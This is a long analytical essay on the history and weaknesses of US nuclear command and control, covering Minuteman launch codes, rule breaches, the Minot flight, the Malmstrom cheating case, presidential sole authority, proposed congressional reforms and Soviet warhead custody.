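Blair was a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974, according to *Bruce Blair on a Nuclear Debate* (Jacobson, 2018), and later wrote a highly classified study of the command system for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. He knew the panels first-hand for only about two years, but press reports extended his claim to the whole period from 1962 to 1977. The starting date looks too early, since the Pentagon was still waiting for a feasibility report on a Minuteman lock in August 1963.

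The House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon whether the reports were true. The Pentagon replied that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable a MM ICBM" (a Minuteman missile), according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). The blog Commonplace Facts (2020) quotes another part of the reply, in which the military said that enabling and launching are separate processes that depend on codes not stored in the launch centres.

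In 2015 Blair responded with the unclassified Minuteman operating manual in force in June 1973. It has a picture of the panel with its eight thumbwheels at zero, and under "normal conditions" the wheels were to be "set at 00000000". This alone doesn't prove that the zeros were the working code, because a combination lock can have a normal position for when nobody is using it. The March 1978 manual also has a normal setting, a repeated "P7", although by then crews needed a real code.

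The launch checklists are better evidence. In the 1973 version, a crew member turned a switch to enable the missiles, and no step called for a code. The 1978 version adds a step for entering an unlock code before turning the switch. If a crew in 1973 did not touch the thumbwheels before a launch, the system must have worked with them set to zeros. The journalist Eric Schlosser reported in a *New Yorker* article, quoted in The Candler Blog's *The Truths Behind 'Dr. Strangelove'* (2014), that more than one source had told him the code was the same at every Minuteman site. His report supports Blair's general point, though not the particular digits.

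Both sides may be literally right. In the 1973 manual, turning the switch released a separate "secure code" from the panel for transmission to the missiles, so the zeros may have been the setting that released the code rather than the code itself. Crews also tested the enabling mechanism every day with a test code, according to *Missile Combat Crew Selection and Training* (2016), so they would have had no reason to send the real code outside a war.

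Neither reading helps the Air Force much. According to SAC's own history for 1977, which Blair quotes, the enabling code was kept inside the launch centre until that year, so the crew had access to it whatever its digits were.

Bellovin objected in June 2004 that Blair had confused a PAL with a launch-enable system. Bellovin was right about the hardware, and Blair (2014) made the same distinction in *Mad Fiction*, a review of Schlosser's book on nuclear accidents, where he wrote that the switch unlocked the missile and not the warhead. The zeros are therefore not evidence that a PAL failed. SAC also did not disobey Kennedy's order of June 1962, which did not cover these missiles, though Blair thought SAC had violated its spirit.

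The failure is still serious despite the correction. The launch-enable system was the lock meant to stop a launch centre's crew, or intruders who had overpowered them, from launching a missile without authorization. Bellovin was not surprised by the zeros, given how much the Pentagon worried about locks preventing authorized use. He also accepted Blair's argument that the silos were at risk of capture.

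### Rivet Save

The 1977 change that took the code out of the launch centres was part of a programme called Rivet Save.

Until July 1977, both officers had to stay awake while they were underground, taking turns with a second crew that rested above them. In the National Park Service's *Missileers*, former officer Craig Manson recalls "horrible" forty-hour tours, with 24 hours underground, in blocks of eight, and 16 hours upstairs. Strategic Air Command then introduced a single 24-hour shift, during which one officer could sleep in the launch centre. It no longer needed a second crew on site, and the number of crew members fell by a third, according to Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT)*.

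Besides removing the code, SAC installed a new panel that would enable the missiles, or prepare them to accept a launch command, only after the crew entered a code from the launch order. An officer at Air Force Global Strike Command compares enabling a missile to cocking a pistol. According to the SAC history, both changes were meant to prevent an unauthorized launch "while one crewmember slept".

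Blair calls this the first technical obstacle to a launch without proper authority. That slightly overstates it, because one crew already needed a vote from another launch centre, at least for a prompt launch. But two crews acting together could have supplied both votes, and before 1977 they would also have had the code.

Blair had campaigned for the change. After leaving the Air Force in 1974, he warned it, first by letter and then through Congress, that terrorists might seize a launch centre. In 1977 he and Garry Brewer published an article on the danger. The article probably came too late to cause the change, although Bellovin believed it drew a swift official reaction. Nuclear Companion dates Rivet Save to the mid-1970s, and the SAC history gives the sleeping officer as the reason for the change. Blair's earlier letters may have helped.

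Rivet Save may also be what Admiral Holland meant when he wrote that the Air Force itself chose the Minuteman locks to compensate for smaller crews. If so, he was right about the working code but not about the earlier code, which was set to zeros.

### Breaches of the two-person rule

According to Blair, sleeping on duty before 1977 was one of many "field procedures" that broke the rules and that the Air Force ignored. An officer who stayed awake still could not open the red box that held the launch keys and authentication documents alone, because each officer put his own padlock on it. Seals on the launch panels would reveal tampering, but only at the next inspection.

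Crews also broke the rules that applied while an officer slept. The blast door must stay closed during that time, because an intruder would have to overpower only the officer who was awake. *The slow-motion crisis in America's nuclear force* (Lefkowitz, 2014) lists a breach of this rule among the missile force's troubles over the previous year. Opening the eight-ton door means working a hydraulic hand pump, so a tired officer who expected a visitor would have been tempted to leave it open.

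In April 2013 the Air Force took away the launch authority of 17 officers in the 91st Operations Group, a missile unit, because they had not met safety standards. Lefkowitz writes that at least one of the failures involved a possible compromise of launch codes. A code that must come from outside the crew protects against the crew acting alone only if people handle it properly.

### Missing locks and open exceptions

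Bellovin notes that some weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no PALs twelve years after Kennedy's order, although the AEC had expected to finish the work in about two years. In 1974 the army and air force of one of those countries apparently confronted each other over American weapons, although another account describes a quarrel between two NATO members. Either version resembles the "Colonel's Revolt" that Holifield had discussed with Agnew on their tour of the bases. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly discovered that many tactical weapons lacked PALs, and fitting them took another two years.

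In 1981, about half the weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks. This was a less alarming gap, because the locks gave some protection. The last of them reportedly stayed in use until 1987.

Even a weapon with a modern PAL might not have it switched on. According to Blair, crews of alert bombers such as the B-1 zeroed the PALs when the bombs came out of storage and relied on a coded switch in the cockpit, which left the PALs off when the bombs were closest to use.

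A Minuteman launch normally requires votes from two crews, but Blair confirms that a single crew's vote will launch the whole squadron's missiles when a timer runs out, unless a surviving crew vetoes it. This exception became much less dangerous once the crew also needed a code from outside.

In the 1990s, a secret Pentagon investigation found another weakness, in the naval radio network that carries launch orders to submarines in the Atlantic. Hackers could have taken over the main transmitting station and operated it remotely. The Navy rewrote its procedures so that crews would not immediately carry out a launch order that came without warning, which probably explains why submarines would surface to confirm one. The Air Force did not give its Minuteman crews a similar instruction, because they might lose their missiles if they delayed during a surprise attack.

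Codes can also leak. Christopher Cooke, a deputy commander in the Titan II missile force, gave the Soviet Union information about launch codes and attack options. According to Blair, the leak affected much more than the Titan II because the rest of the nuclear force used the same codes. Among other things, Cooke had compromised a word that appeared in every order to carry out the main war plan. If the Soviets had learned its meaning, they could have recognized a launch order before American crews had finished authenticating it. The Air Force changed the word when the full extent of the leak became clear.

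### The flight from Minot

On 30 August 2007, a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana carrying six cruise missiles with nuclear warheads. The crew did not know the warheads were aboard.

Four groups should have checked the missiles before takeoff but did not follow the procedures, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*. An officer in the bomber's crew had to make the last check, confirming by eye that the right missiles were on board. The missiles hung from two pylons, or mounts, and the crew inspected only the pylon with the correct, inert missiles. The weapons sat on the ramp at Barksdale for nine hours before a ground team came to remove them.

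Lefkowitz writes that the weapons sat at Barksdale for 36 hours before anyone noticed. The 36 hours probably began when workers loaded the weapons at Minot.

All four checks at Minot probably failed because the staff shared a habit of assuming that someone else had looked, which is the social shirking that Sagan warned about. If the checks were independent and each missed such an error one time in twenty (an assumed figure), all four would miss it only about six times in a million (0.05⁴).

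The flight broke the rules because nobody had authorized moving the nuclear weapons it carried or knew they were being moved. Schlosser wrote that it had broken a ban on carrying nuclear weapons by air over the United States, but Blair points out that air transport was the preferred method under the regulations of the time.

Any locks on the missiles and warheads would still have delayed a thief. But guards and the two-person rule depend on people knowing that an object is a nuclear weapon. Once the staff at Minot mistook these missiles for inert ones, nobody had a reason to protect them as weapons or report them missing.

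Larry Welch, a retired general who had commanded SAC, led an investigation of the causes by a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. The task force's unanimous report made 16 recommendations.

### Cheating at Malmstrom

In early 2014 an investigation into drug use led the Air Force to discover that missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana were cheating on their monthly certification exams. The base was home to 150 Minuteman missiles. NTI's *Cheating, Drugs, and the Nuclear Codes* reports that 34 officers were implicated at first and that 92 had lost their certification by the end. The Arms Control Association reports that the 92 were nearly half of the base's 190 missile officers, and that the Pentagon began a review of the whole nuclear force.

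Missile crews have to show at least once a month that they know the procedures for carrying out war orders, and anyone who fails a test is retrained and retested. *Missile Combat Crew Selection and Training* describes a standard that left no "margin for error", which gives officers a strong reason to hide small gaps in their knowledge. If an officer cheats on an exam, his commanders no longer know whether he understands the rules that prevent unauthorized launches, though he isn't necessarily more likely to launch a missile without orders.

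The case also exposed a weakness in the Personnel Reliability Program, which relies partly on members to watch one another and report problems. If the base had paired its 190 officers at random, the chance that both members of a crew were among the 92 would have been

(92/190) × (91/189) = 0.233

or about 23 percent. The chance that at least one of them was is about 74 percent. Officers who share a forbidden practice are poorly placed to report each other for it, and in this case an unrelated drug inquiry exposed them.

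### What the overseers did not know

Blair describes a case similar to McNamara's, in which senior civilians whose job was to align the war plan with presidential policy could not inspect the "black book" of strike options in the president's briefcase. They gained access only when Caspar Weinberger, President Reagan's defense secretary, insisted on it.

Blair also contrasts the Air Force's 1962 assurance that Minuteman safety was perfect with a crew manual from the same year. In the manual, a certain alarm meant that about half the conditions for a launch had been met, and that one more error or fault could start a countdown. The crew could prevent this for about two hours and forty minutes. After that, according to Blair, the remaining measure was to park a truck on the silo lid, in the hope that the truck would fall in and crush the missile when the lid opened. Crews parked trucks on silo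 lids several times during the Cold War, sometimes because of false indications that a launch had begun.

He accuses the Air Force of misleading Congress again in its answer about the zeros. The answer included a picture of the newer panel and described the outside code as the practice in the 1970s and later, but didn't mention that SAC had introduced it in 1977. A member of Congress who read this would have had no reason to ask what crews did before then.

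Inspections can mislead overseers even when nobody intends to deceive them. After the Minot flight, Welch told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the scope of nuclear inspections had shrunk until they "don't really demonstrate operational readiness", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*. A unit could therefore pass without being ready. About three and a half years after the flight, the Defense Science Board reported progress but also serious remaining problems. Kristensen notes in *Defense Science Board* that the board now recommended fewer inspections. That recommendation is compatible with Welch's criticism, since frequent inspections can still test the wrong things.

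When the Malmstrom scandal broke, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel chose Welch to help lead the new review. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Investigator praised Air Force's nuclear unit* reported that he had earlier praised the force he now had to investigate. Welch had a reputation for honesty and had led the critical inquiry into Minot. His praise suggests that even an experienced outsider can miss what crews conceal from their commanders.

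The Air Force does collect reports of smaller problems, which it calls "Dull Sword" incidents. Blair obtained a list of nearly 1,500 of them between 2009 and 2013, or roughly 300 a year, through a freedom of information request. They ranged from mechanical faults in weapons and handling equipment to security lapses and violations of safety rules, some of them intentional. The total is a poor measure of the danger of unauthorized use because it mixes broken equipment with deliberate misconduct, and a high number may also reflect honest reporting. The intentional violations matter most here, but Blair does not say how many there were.

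### Five types of failure

Most of these cases fall into five types, and a stronger lock would have helped with only some of them.

| Type of failure | Cases | Would a stronger lock have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Key stored with the lock | Minuteman code before 1977 | No, because the crew already had the code |
| Rule relaxed for convenience | Sleeping crews; open blast door; exam cheating | Partly, since an outside code limits what one officer can do |
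| Exception left open | Weapons without PALs in 1974; PALs zeroed on alert bombers; single-crew vote | Yes for the weapons without PALs; the other two were deliberate choices |
| Inventory lost | Flight from Minot | Only by delaying a thief |
| Overseer misinformed | McNamara; Congress in 2014; narrow inspections | No |

Cooke's leak does not fit neatly into the table, because he had legitimate access to the codes and the damage spread because the whole force shared them. The naval transmitter does not fit neatly either, since it could have sent a false order to crews whose own equipment was working.

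The weapons without PALs are the only clear case of missing hardware. The other failures arose mainly from how people set up the locks, followed the rules or reported to their superiors, which agrees with what Feaver told the Senate about past reviews. These failures also tended to last. The Minuteman code stayed in the launch centres for years, perhaps because a lock with a known code causes no trouble in daily use, whereas a jammed lock would be found at the next test.

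### Limits of the evidence

There is no known case of an unauthorized launch of an American nuclear weapon, but this record is evidence only against a fairly high annual risk. Suppose the risk were the same every year and each year were independent. If the annual risk were 5 percent, the chance of sixty years without an unauthorized launch would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5 percent, so a risk that high is unlikely. If the annual risk were 1 percent, the chance would be 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55 percent. A 1 percent annual risk would be alarming for a nuclear weapon, but sixty years without a launch is not enough to distinguish it from a risk of one in a million.

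It is also unclear whether the controls prevented any unauthorized launches, since nobody with access may ever have seriously tried. In the known cases, other safeguards remained in place when one failed. For example, the Minuteman crews had the code but still needed two key turns and normally a vote from another crew. Nobody outside the government can say how close any of these failures came to a launch.

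The known cases are probably not representative. Blair happened to have served in a launch centre, a drug inquiry happened to uncover the cheating, and Schlosser and Blair obtained other evidence only by requesting secret documents. One of Schlosser's documents lists at least 1,200 weapons involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968. Most of the known cases also come from the Air Force. The Navy may have had fewer failures, or fewer of its failures may have become public.

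## Why nothing checks the president

Even if the locks and crews worked perfectly, they would not stop a reckless order from the president. Several people may talk to him before he gives one, but he doesn't need any of them to agree.

### From warning to launch order

Feaver distinguishes cases in which "the military wakes up the president" from those in which the president wakes up the military. The steps are much the same in both, but the president has a deadline only when an attack is incoming.

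American satellites detect the heat of a large missile launch almost at once. According to Blair, early-warning crews have three minutes from the first reports to judge whether North America is under attack. If it seems to be, officers connect the president to an emergency conference with the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. In exercises and real alerts in the decade before 2018, key advisers often failed to join in time, and sometimes the president was left with only the head of Strategic Command.

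That officer briefs him on the strike options in the "black book". President Carter complained that an earlier version was too dense for a quick decision, and a former military aide compared the simplified one to a "Denny's breakfast menu". The president may also do nothing or ask for a new plan, which Blair estimates could take hours or days. Knight-Boyle explains that when the president wants to discuss nuclear options, the officer running the Pentagon's command centre turns the call into a formal "nuclear decision conference". The president states his choice and proves his identity with the code on his card, and the centre sends the emergency action message.

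Blair's figures for a very fast case add up as follows:

| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| First judgment on the warning | 3 |
| Shortest briefing on the options | 0.5 |
| President's decision | 6 |
| From his order to the launch of up to 400 Minuteman missiles | 5 |
| Total | 14.5 |

A missile from a submarine near the American coast could arrive in 15 minutes, which leaves half a minute to get the president on the line. A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes. Ground radars can detect missiles roughly ten minutes after launch, so in that case they might confirm the satellite warning before the president had to decide.

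Blair calls the pressure on the president "jamming". General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, described a system "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". False alarms make this pressure dangerous. In 1979 Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, received a night-time call reporting 220 Soviet missiles, then a second reporting 2,200. He was preparing to call Carter when he learned in a third call that it was a false alarm, which a failed computer chip had caused.

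To order a first strike, the president can start the conference at any hour through the aide who carries the football. Blair expects him to consult widely, but consultation isn't required. The defense secretary does not confirm the order, contrary to a common belief. Minuteman missiles could launch within five minutes of the order, and submarine missiles in about fifteen. Bombers would take much longer because crews need 12 to 24 hours to load them in peacetime and perhaps eight more to fly within range. A president who chose missiles could therefore complete a first strike as quickly as a retaliatory one, even though no incoming warhead would be forcing him to hurry.

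### How locks strengthen the president

Every check below the president confirms that an order is genuine, but none tests whether the order is sound, so Major Hering's question had no answer. Blair told Jacobson that there was "really no latitude to question an order". He said Cold War planners had assumed that the leadership would be sane.

The locks also make the president more powerful. Before they existed, he had the sole authority to order a launch, but many other people had the means to carry one out. The locks on bombers, which Blair dates to 1970, and the later ones on Minuteman missiles and submarines each took that means away from a group of subordinates without changing the president's authority. He could then keep weapons dispersed and ready to fire without sharing the launch decision with the crews.

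The voting system in a Minuteman squadron protects his orders in a similar way. Suppose that one officer in ten would refuse to launch, an assumed figure. Both members of a crew are willing with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A launch needs votes from two of the five crews, so refusals stop it only if no crew votes or just one does:

0.19⁵ + (5 × 0.81 × 0.19⁴) = 0.0002 + 0.0053 = 0.0055

If a tenth of the officers objected, the order would still fail only about once in 180 times. This estimate omits the timer that can let a single vote take effect and other crews' power to inhibit a launch. The arrangement exists so that the force can still fire after losing some crews, but it also makes conscientious refusal about as ineffective as enemy action at stopping a launch.

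The one practical limit on the president's power is that he needs the officers at a command centre to send his order. They are the last people who could decline before it reaches the crews. Blair writes that the ranking officer on duty in the Pentagon's war room is normally a colonel.

### How the decision came to rest with one person

President Truman took control of the atomic bomb to stop its use. He had played little part in the order to bomb Hiroshima, which the secretary of war and the Army's chief of staff approved. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, later described Truman's role as "one of noninterference".

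On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves reported that a third bomb would be ready in about a week. The chief of staff, George Marshall, wrote back that it was not to be released over Japan "without express authority from the President". Truman told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible.

Truman took the same view in 1948, when the defense secretary wanted the military to have custody of the bombs. He did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. The weapons had no locks, so keeping them out of military hands was the only physical safeguard. That September the National Security Council adopted a paper, NSC-30, that left the decision to the president "when he considers such decision to be required". Knight-Boyle identifies NSC-30 as the first formal statement of sole authority. Sole authority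 rests mainly on policy and on the president's constitutional role as commander-in-chief.

Truman had reserved the decision to use atomic weapons for himself in order to restrain his generals, but he and his successors were soon defending that freedom from allies who wanted to limit it. In 1950 the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, asked for a written promise that Truman would consult him before using atomic weapons. Truman offered only his "desire" to keep Attlee informed. Later agreements with Britain and NATO contained similar escape clauses, such as "if time permits".

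The modern justification for the arrangement is that one person can decide faster than a committee, which became important with long-range missiles. Truman had not chosen it for that reason. Kennedy told the Danish foreign minister in 1962 that there was no logical reason for the president to make the decision, and that "history had given him this power".

### Permission in advance

Predelegation was the main exception to the president's sole authority. In the 1950s the United States had almost no early warning of an attack and no efficient way to send orders to its forces. Eisenhower authorised air defence commanders in April 1956 to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory. In 1959 he approved broader instructions that let certain commanders respond to a major attack if they could not reach him in time.

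Some standing orders left even less room for judgment. Until 1968, orders code-named Furtherance called for a "full nuclear response" against the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. China would have been a target even if it had taken no part in the attack. In October 1968, all the advisers who met President Johnson on the subject urged him to change the orders. He did, and also told commanders to answer a conventional attack with conventional forces only.

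Better warning and communications made it easier for later presidents to withdraw such permissions. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officials gradually recognized that "the risks outweighed the benefits". Predelegation had never checked the president, since it gave a similar power to more people. But withdrawing it made his few minutes on the telephone more important, because commanders could no longer act on their own if an attack killed him before he decided.

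### Relying on officers to refuse

Nobody has a formal veto, so officials who feared a president have tried to make sure that someone would hear of a strange order before it took effect.

In 1974, as President Nixon's behaviour grew erratic, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger is said to have told the military to check any nuclear order from Nixon with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger. Knight-Boyle states this as fact, citing a 2014 newspaper obituary. Blair writes that both secretaries "reportedly" gave the instruction, citing a 2017 magazine article. Neither cites a written order from 1974. The story may well be true, but the exact wording of the instruction matters, because asking to be warned about a nuclear order is much less serious than requiring approval for it.

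The case of General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs in January 2021, is better documented. After the attack on the Capitol, he advised officers in the nuclear command system to call him if President Trump gave a nuclear order, according to Knight-Boyle. He had also called his Chinese counterpart to say that the United States was not planning an attack. Milley defended the calls and his review of launch procedures before a House committee that September.

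According to the Congressional Research Service, Milley told Congress in a memorandum the same month that he was in the "chain of communication" but not in the chain of command. He said his role in a decision conference was to help authenticate the order and make sure the president was "fully informed". This is Milley's own account, written after the event and under criticism. If it is accurate, he was asking officers to include him in a conversation he was already supposed to be part of. Officers had no duty to let Milley or Schlesinger block an order.

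In April 2026, a retired CIA analyst made a more dramatic claim on a podcast, saying that Trump had tried to use the nuclear codes and that the current chairman had stopped him. IBTimes UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?* reports that nobody has corroborated this and that the White House called it false.

Kehler offered a more general reassurance in November 2017, when he argued at the first congressional hearing on the subject in more than four decades that officers must refuse an illegal order, including a nuclear one. He has also written that they must follow orders "provided they are legal and have come from competent authority". An order is legal under the law of armed conflict if the strike is necessary, distinguishes military targets from civilians, and causes no civilian harm out of proportion to its purpose.

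Kehler told Knight-Boyle that if a president called without warning, he would want to know why they were discussing nuclear weapons at all and would say "we need more information". He could not imagine officers simply obeying an illegal order, though he admitted it was theoretically possible.

Blair was unconvinced because the Pentagon normally sends a launch order straight to the crews. The head of Strategic Command would receive it at the same moment, so any order he sent to stop the launch would almost certainly arrive too late. Kehler's safeguard therefore depends on what officers do during the conference. The Congressional Research Service thinks doubts about legality would more likely lead to discussion and a modified order than to a refusal.

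The legal standard also permits a great deal. Military lawyers have already approved the plans in the black book for certain circumstances. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner on the Joint Staff, told Knight-Boyle he would consider a strike that killed 7 million Russian civilians proportionate if the president's advisers could show that it would save 170 million Americans. An officer who thought such an order legal but disastrous would have no right to refuse it, and disobeying a lawful order in wartime can carry the death penalty.

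Refusal is most plausible when a president demands an unprompted strike in peacetime, a case that Kehler and Weaver both consider extremely unlikely. In a war, a president has much more legal room to order a strike and can more easily give a reason for it. Weaver said there was not much protection against "the president being erratic in a war". At the 2017 hearing, Senator Ed Markey objected to "trusting the generals to be a check on the President". Blair adds that officers who became a dependable check would weaken civilian control of the military, which sole authority was meant to protect.

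### Requiring a declaration of war

Markey and Representative Ted Lieu want Congress to decide whether the United States uses nuclear weapons first. They have introduced their bill several times since 2017, most recently in January 2025. Sirota's *How To Stop Trump From Blowing Up The World* quotes its two main clauses. The bill forbids spending federal money on a first-use strike unless Congress has declared war and expressly authorized such a strike. It defines first use as a nuclear attack made before the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have confirmed to the president that there "has been a nuclear strike" on the United States, its territories or its allies.

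Sirota argues that the bill would help officers reject an order. This seems right, and it partly answers the national security experts Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, who warned that a safeguard is unreliable if it depends on military disobedience "without clear legal backing". Under the bill, an officer would only have to know whether Congress had voted, rather than decide whether 7 million deaths were proportionate.

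The bill's definition of first use may cover more than its supporters intend. While missiles are still in the air, arguably no nuclear strike has taken place, so the bill might forbid launching on warning. The definition also requires the two officials to confirm the attack. If neither had joined the conference, which Blair says has happened, even retaliation might count as first use.

Blair called the bill a good step but said Congress might be too slow if North Korea were about to launch. He also said that once Congress had authorized nuclear use, the president could still make a terrible decision months later, when circumstances had changed. Knight-Boyle adds that presidents often fight without a declaration of war, and that limiting a commander-in-chief's choice of weapons during a war could raise serious constitutional problems. Supporters rely on Congress's power over spending, which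 Sirota considers largely unchallenged.

### Requiring a second official

Betts and Waxman proposed a smaller change. Before a first strike, the defense secretary would certify that the order really came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. Either could delegate this, and the requirement would not apply "under conditions of enemy attack". Representative Scott Peters introduced a related bill in 2025 that would require the defense secretary to certify to Congress that a first-strike order was valid and legal.

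The defense secretary's certificate would guard against a forged order, a danger Blair thinks is growing as hackers improve. It would add another identity check to those the system already has. The attorney general's certificate would be a new kind of check, but Blair warns that it would become a rubber stamp unless lawyers set firm guidelines beforehand.

Critics say any added step would slow a response and weaken deterrence. This objection is weak against a rule that applies only to first use, because the president would then have time to consult. The harder problem is deciding when the exemption for enemy attack begins. Knight-Boyle fears that a dispute over this could confuse the chain of command during a crisis.

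She also objects that one official might be dead or out of reach. Lawmakers could deal with that by letting any one of several people give consent, much as a threshold scheme lets a group act when a member is missing. But this would not make those people independent of the president.

The president chooses his defense secretary and attorney general, and can dismiss them. Suppose each person he might appoint had an even chance of refusing a particular order. One official would block it half the time. But if the president could replace up to three officials who refused, it would take four refusals in a row to stop him, and the chance of that is 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent. He could hardly do this with missiles on the way, but he would have time before a first strike. The same problem arises for any leader who appoints the people who must approve his requests, including the head of an AI company.

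Members of Congress are more independent, because the president neither appoints nor dismisses them. In the 1980s, according to Scientific American, Jeremy Stone, then head of the Federation of American Scientists, proposed forbidding a first strike unless the president had consulted senior members of Congress. Consultation would be faster than a vote and would probably raise fewer constitutional questions, but the president could still order the strike if the members objected.

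Giving them or cabinet members a real veto would raise the constitutional objection again. Knight-Boyle considers cabinet members especially unsuitable because nobody elected them. Blair doubted that Congress could dictate the chain of command directly. He suggested that it withhold money for new nuclear weapons until the Pentagon designed an acceptable procedure of its own.

### Removing the deadline

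Blair also wanted to remove the deadline, because adding people to a six-minute decision would not make it a good one. He proposed eliminating the vulnerable silo-based missiles and ending the option to launch on warning. The United States would rely on submarines, which can wait for months, and would spend first on protecting the president and his communications. He wanted a law against first use and regular briefings for congressional leaders on war plans.

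Officials had raised similar doubts for decades. In a 1979 memorandum published by the National Security Archive (2019), William Odom of the White House staff argued that warning systems were "just not good enough" to justify a launch. A critic in the same administration wrote that a president could decide in a few minutes but that policy should not require it. Under President Reagan's directive on the subject, the United States would not rely irrevocably on launching on warning, but it would keep Soviet planners unsure of what it might do.

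Defenders of the current posture say that no president has to launch quickly and that having the option strengthens deterrence. Weaver also worries about taking silo missiles off alert. He says their guidance systems often fail to restart after being switched off and that in a crisis both sides might race to put their missiles back on alert. The side that finished first would then have a reason to strike.

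Scientific American answers the argument from speed by citing a 2012 Pentagon assessment, which concluded that even a Russian first strike would have "little to no effect" on America's assured ability to retaliate. The assessment is strong evidence that enough weapons would survive, but weaker evidence that a president and a working command system would survive to use them, which is why Blair put protecting the president and command system first.

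A ban on first use has a separate drawback. Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that allies without nuclear weapons want the United States to keep the threat of using its own against an enemy that inflicts extreme damage on them. She also describes "decide under attack", another way to gain time, in which the president would order retaliation but delay it until a set hour. He could presumably cancel the order if the warning proved false. Dumbacher expects the military to reject this too, because of its effect on deterrence and on allies' confidence.

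Blair also considered the Twenty-fifth Amendment, which lets the vice president and a majority of the cabinet transfer power from a president who is unable to do the job. He feared it would be too slow once a president had begun giving orders. It also depends on people the president chose.

### Bills and policy in late 2026

No reform had become law by late 2026. The United States had not ruled out using nuclear weapons first, and the Congressional Research Service still described the president's authority to order their use as sole. The Service listed four sets of bills before Congress: the Markey-Lieu bill, the Peters bill, a declaration of no first use, and H.R. 8902. The last would require the defense secretary to notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order without a declaration of war, but it would not give Congress a vote on the order.

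The U.S. Senate's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* had seven sponsors, including Markey. Common Dreams' *How to Get Mad King Trump's Tiny Fingers Off the Nuclear Button*, an opinion piece favouring reform, counts 26 co-sponsors in the House and says that neither chamber had held a hearing on the bill. In 2018, Blair predicted that such efforts would fail because too few Republicans would support them and because some Democrats also saw a benefit in keeping enemies uncertain.

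In May, Slovic and McDermott (2026) argued in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* that the war with Iran had raised the risk of an unwise nuclear decision. By the start of November, more than 200 organizations were urging Congress to prevent a nuclear attack on Iran, according to *Coalition Urges Congress to Stop Trump From Nuking Iran* (Kyrylenko, 2026).

War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* reports that the Senate failed to pass a resolution challenging Trump's war powers in Iran, and that its annual defence bill had been stuck since July. In response to other recent laws, the administration had said that it did not believe Congress had the authority to limit its power. The administration might therefore openly resist a law limiting the first use of nuclear weapons, and officers at the command centre would then have to choose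 between obeying the law and obeying the president.

Elbridge Colby, a senior defence official, told the Senate that the Pentagon was "increasing [nuclear] options available to the President" (Klippenstein, 2026, *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button*). More options might let a president avoid a very large strike, or they might make a small one more tempting.

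## How the Soviet Union and Russia control their weapons

Pavel Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, concludes that the Soviet leader, unlike the American president, almost certainly could not order a nuclear launch alone, though he acknowledges that there is no reliable information on exactly who had to agree. The Soviet Union also rejected predelegation, the practice of authorizing lower-ranking officers in advance to launch, which Blair calls "anathema" in its political culture of top-down control. It relied on keeping the warheads, codes and missiles in different hands, so that a disloyal commander would never have everything he needed.

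### Custody of the warheads

For about a decade, the industry that made Soviet nuclear weapons also stored them, assembled them and delivered them to the troops. The first weapons were stored as separate components that only specialized crews could assemble. Podvig thinks releasing a weapon would have taken a joint decision by the political and military leadership.

In 1958 the job passed to a new branch of the defence ministry, the 12th Main Directorate, known as the 12th GUMO. The American armed forces gained full custody of the weapons at their own storage sites a year later, but the Soviet arrangement kept the weapons further from the people who would fire them. Early Soviet missiles were on duty without warheads, and bombers never carried nuclear weapons on patrol. If an order came, the directorate's personnel would take the weapons from storage to an agreed point and fit them to the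 missiles or load them onto the aircraft. A bomber commander who rebelled would therefore have had to get his bombs from an organization outside his command.

The separation did not cover every weapon. From the late 1950s, ships' crews took custody of nuclear torpedoes and missiles when they went to sea. In the second half of the 1960s, the Soviet Union began keeping missiles in silos, ready to fire, and the directorate handed each one over to its crew once the warhead was attached. At first the weapons had no blocking devices, so nothing physical stopped crews from acting without an order. Crews checked an order by comparing its code with one that the General Staff, the armed forces' central command, had given them in advance.

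The KGB, the Soviet security service, also had a role, though there is less evidence for it. Bellovin describes control by the military, the KGB and a political officer. He adds that when the United States offered lock technology in 1971, the Soviets said they preferred "people watching people who watched still other people". The National Interest's *Warheads and Soviet Chaos* gives the KGB a smaller role, as a traditional backup holder of codes. The KGB's best-documented power was over the leader's bodyguards and telephone lines, which mattered more in 1991 than any code.

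The 12th GUMO still holds Russia's warheads. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) lists large central storage sites, each with smaller units attached. One site, Vologda-20, has units that serve bombers at Soltsy, the navy in Kaliningrad and mobile missiles at Bologoye and Teykovo. The list may not be exact, because it is part of a set of notional warhead records. The project team compiled these records with the help of retired American officials who had worked with the Russians on their inventory system. Podvig writes that Russia still keeps its shorter-range nuclear weapons apart from the forces that would use them. This requires a great deal of transport between storage sites, mostly by rail.

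### Locks that the General Staff opens

In the late 1960s a high-level commission recommended that the Soviet Union plan to absorb a nuclear attack and then retaliate. This plan required a command system that would reliably prevent a launch until the order came and then reliably transmit that order. According to a 2002 interview that Podvig cites, the designers aimed to make an unauthorized launch about as likely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid, though it would probably have been hard to test whether they succeeded.

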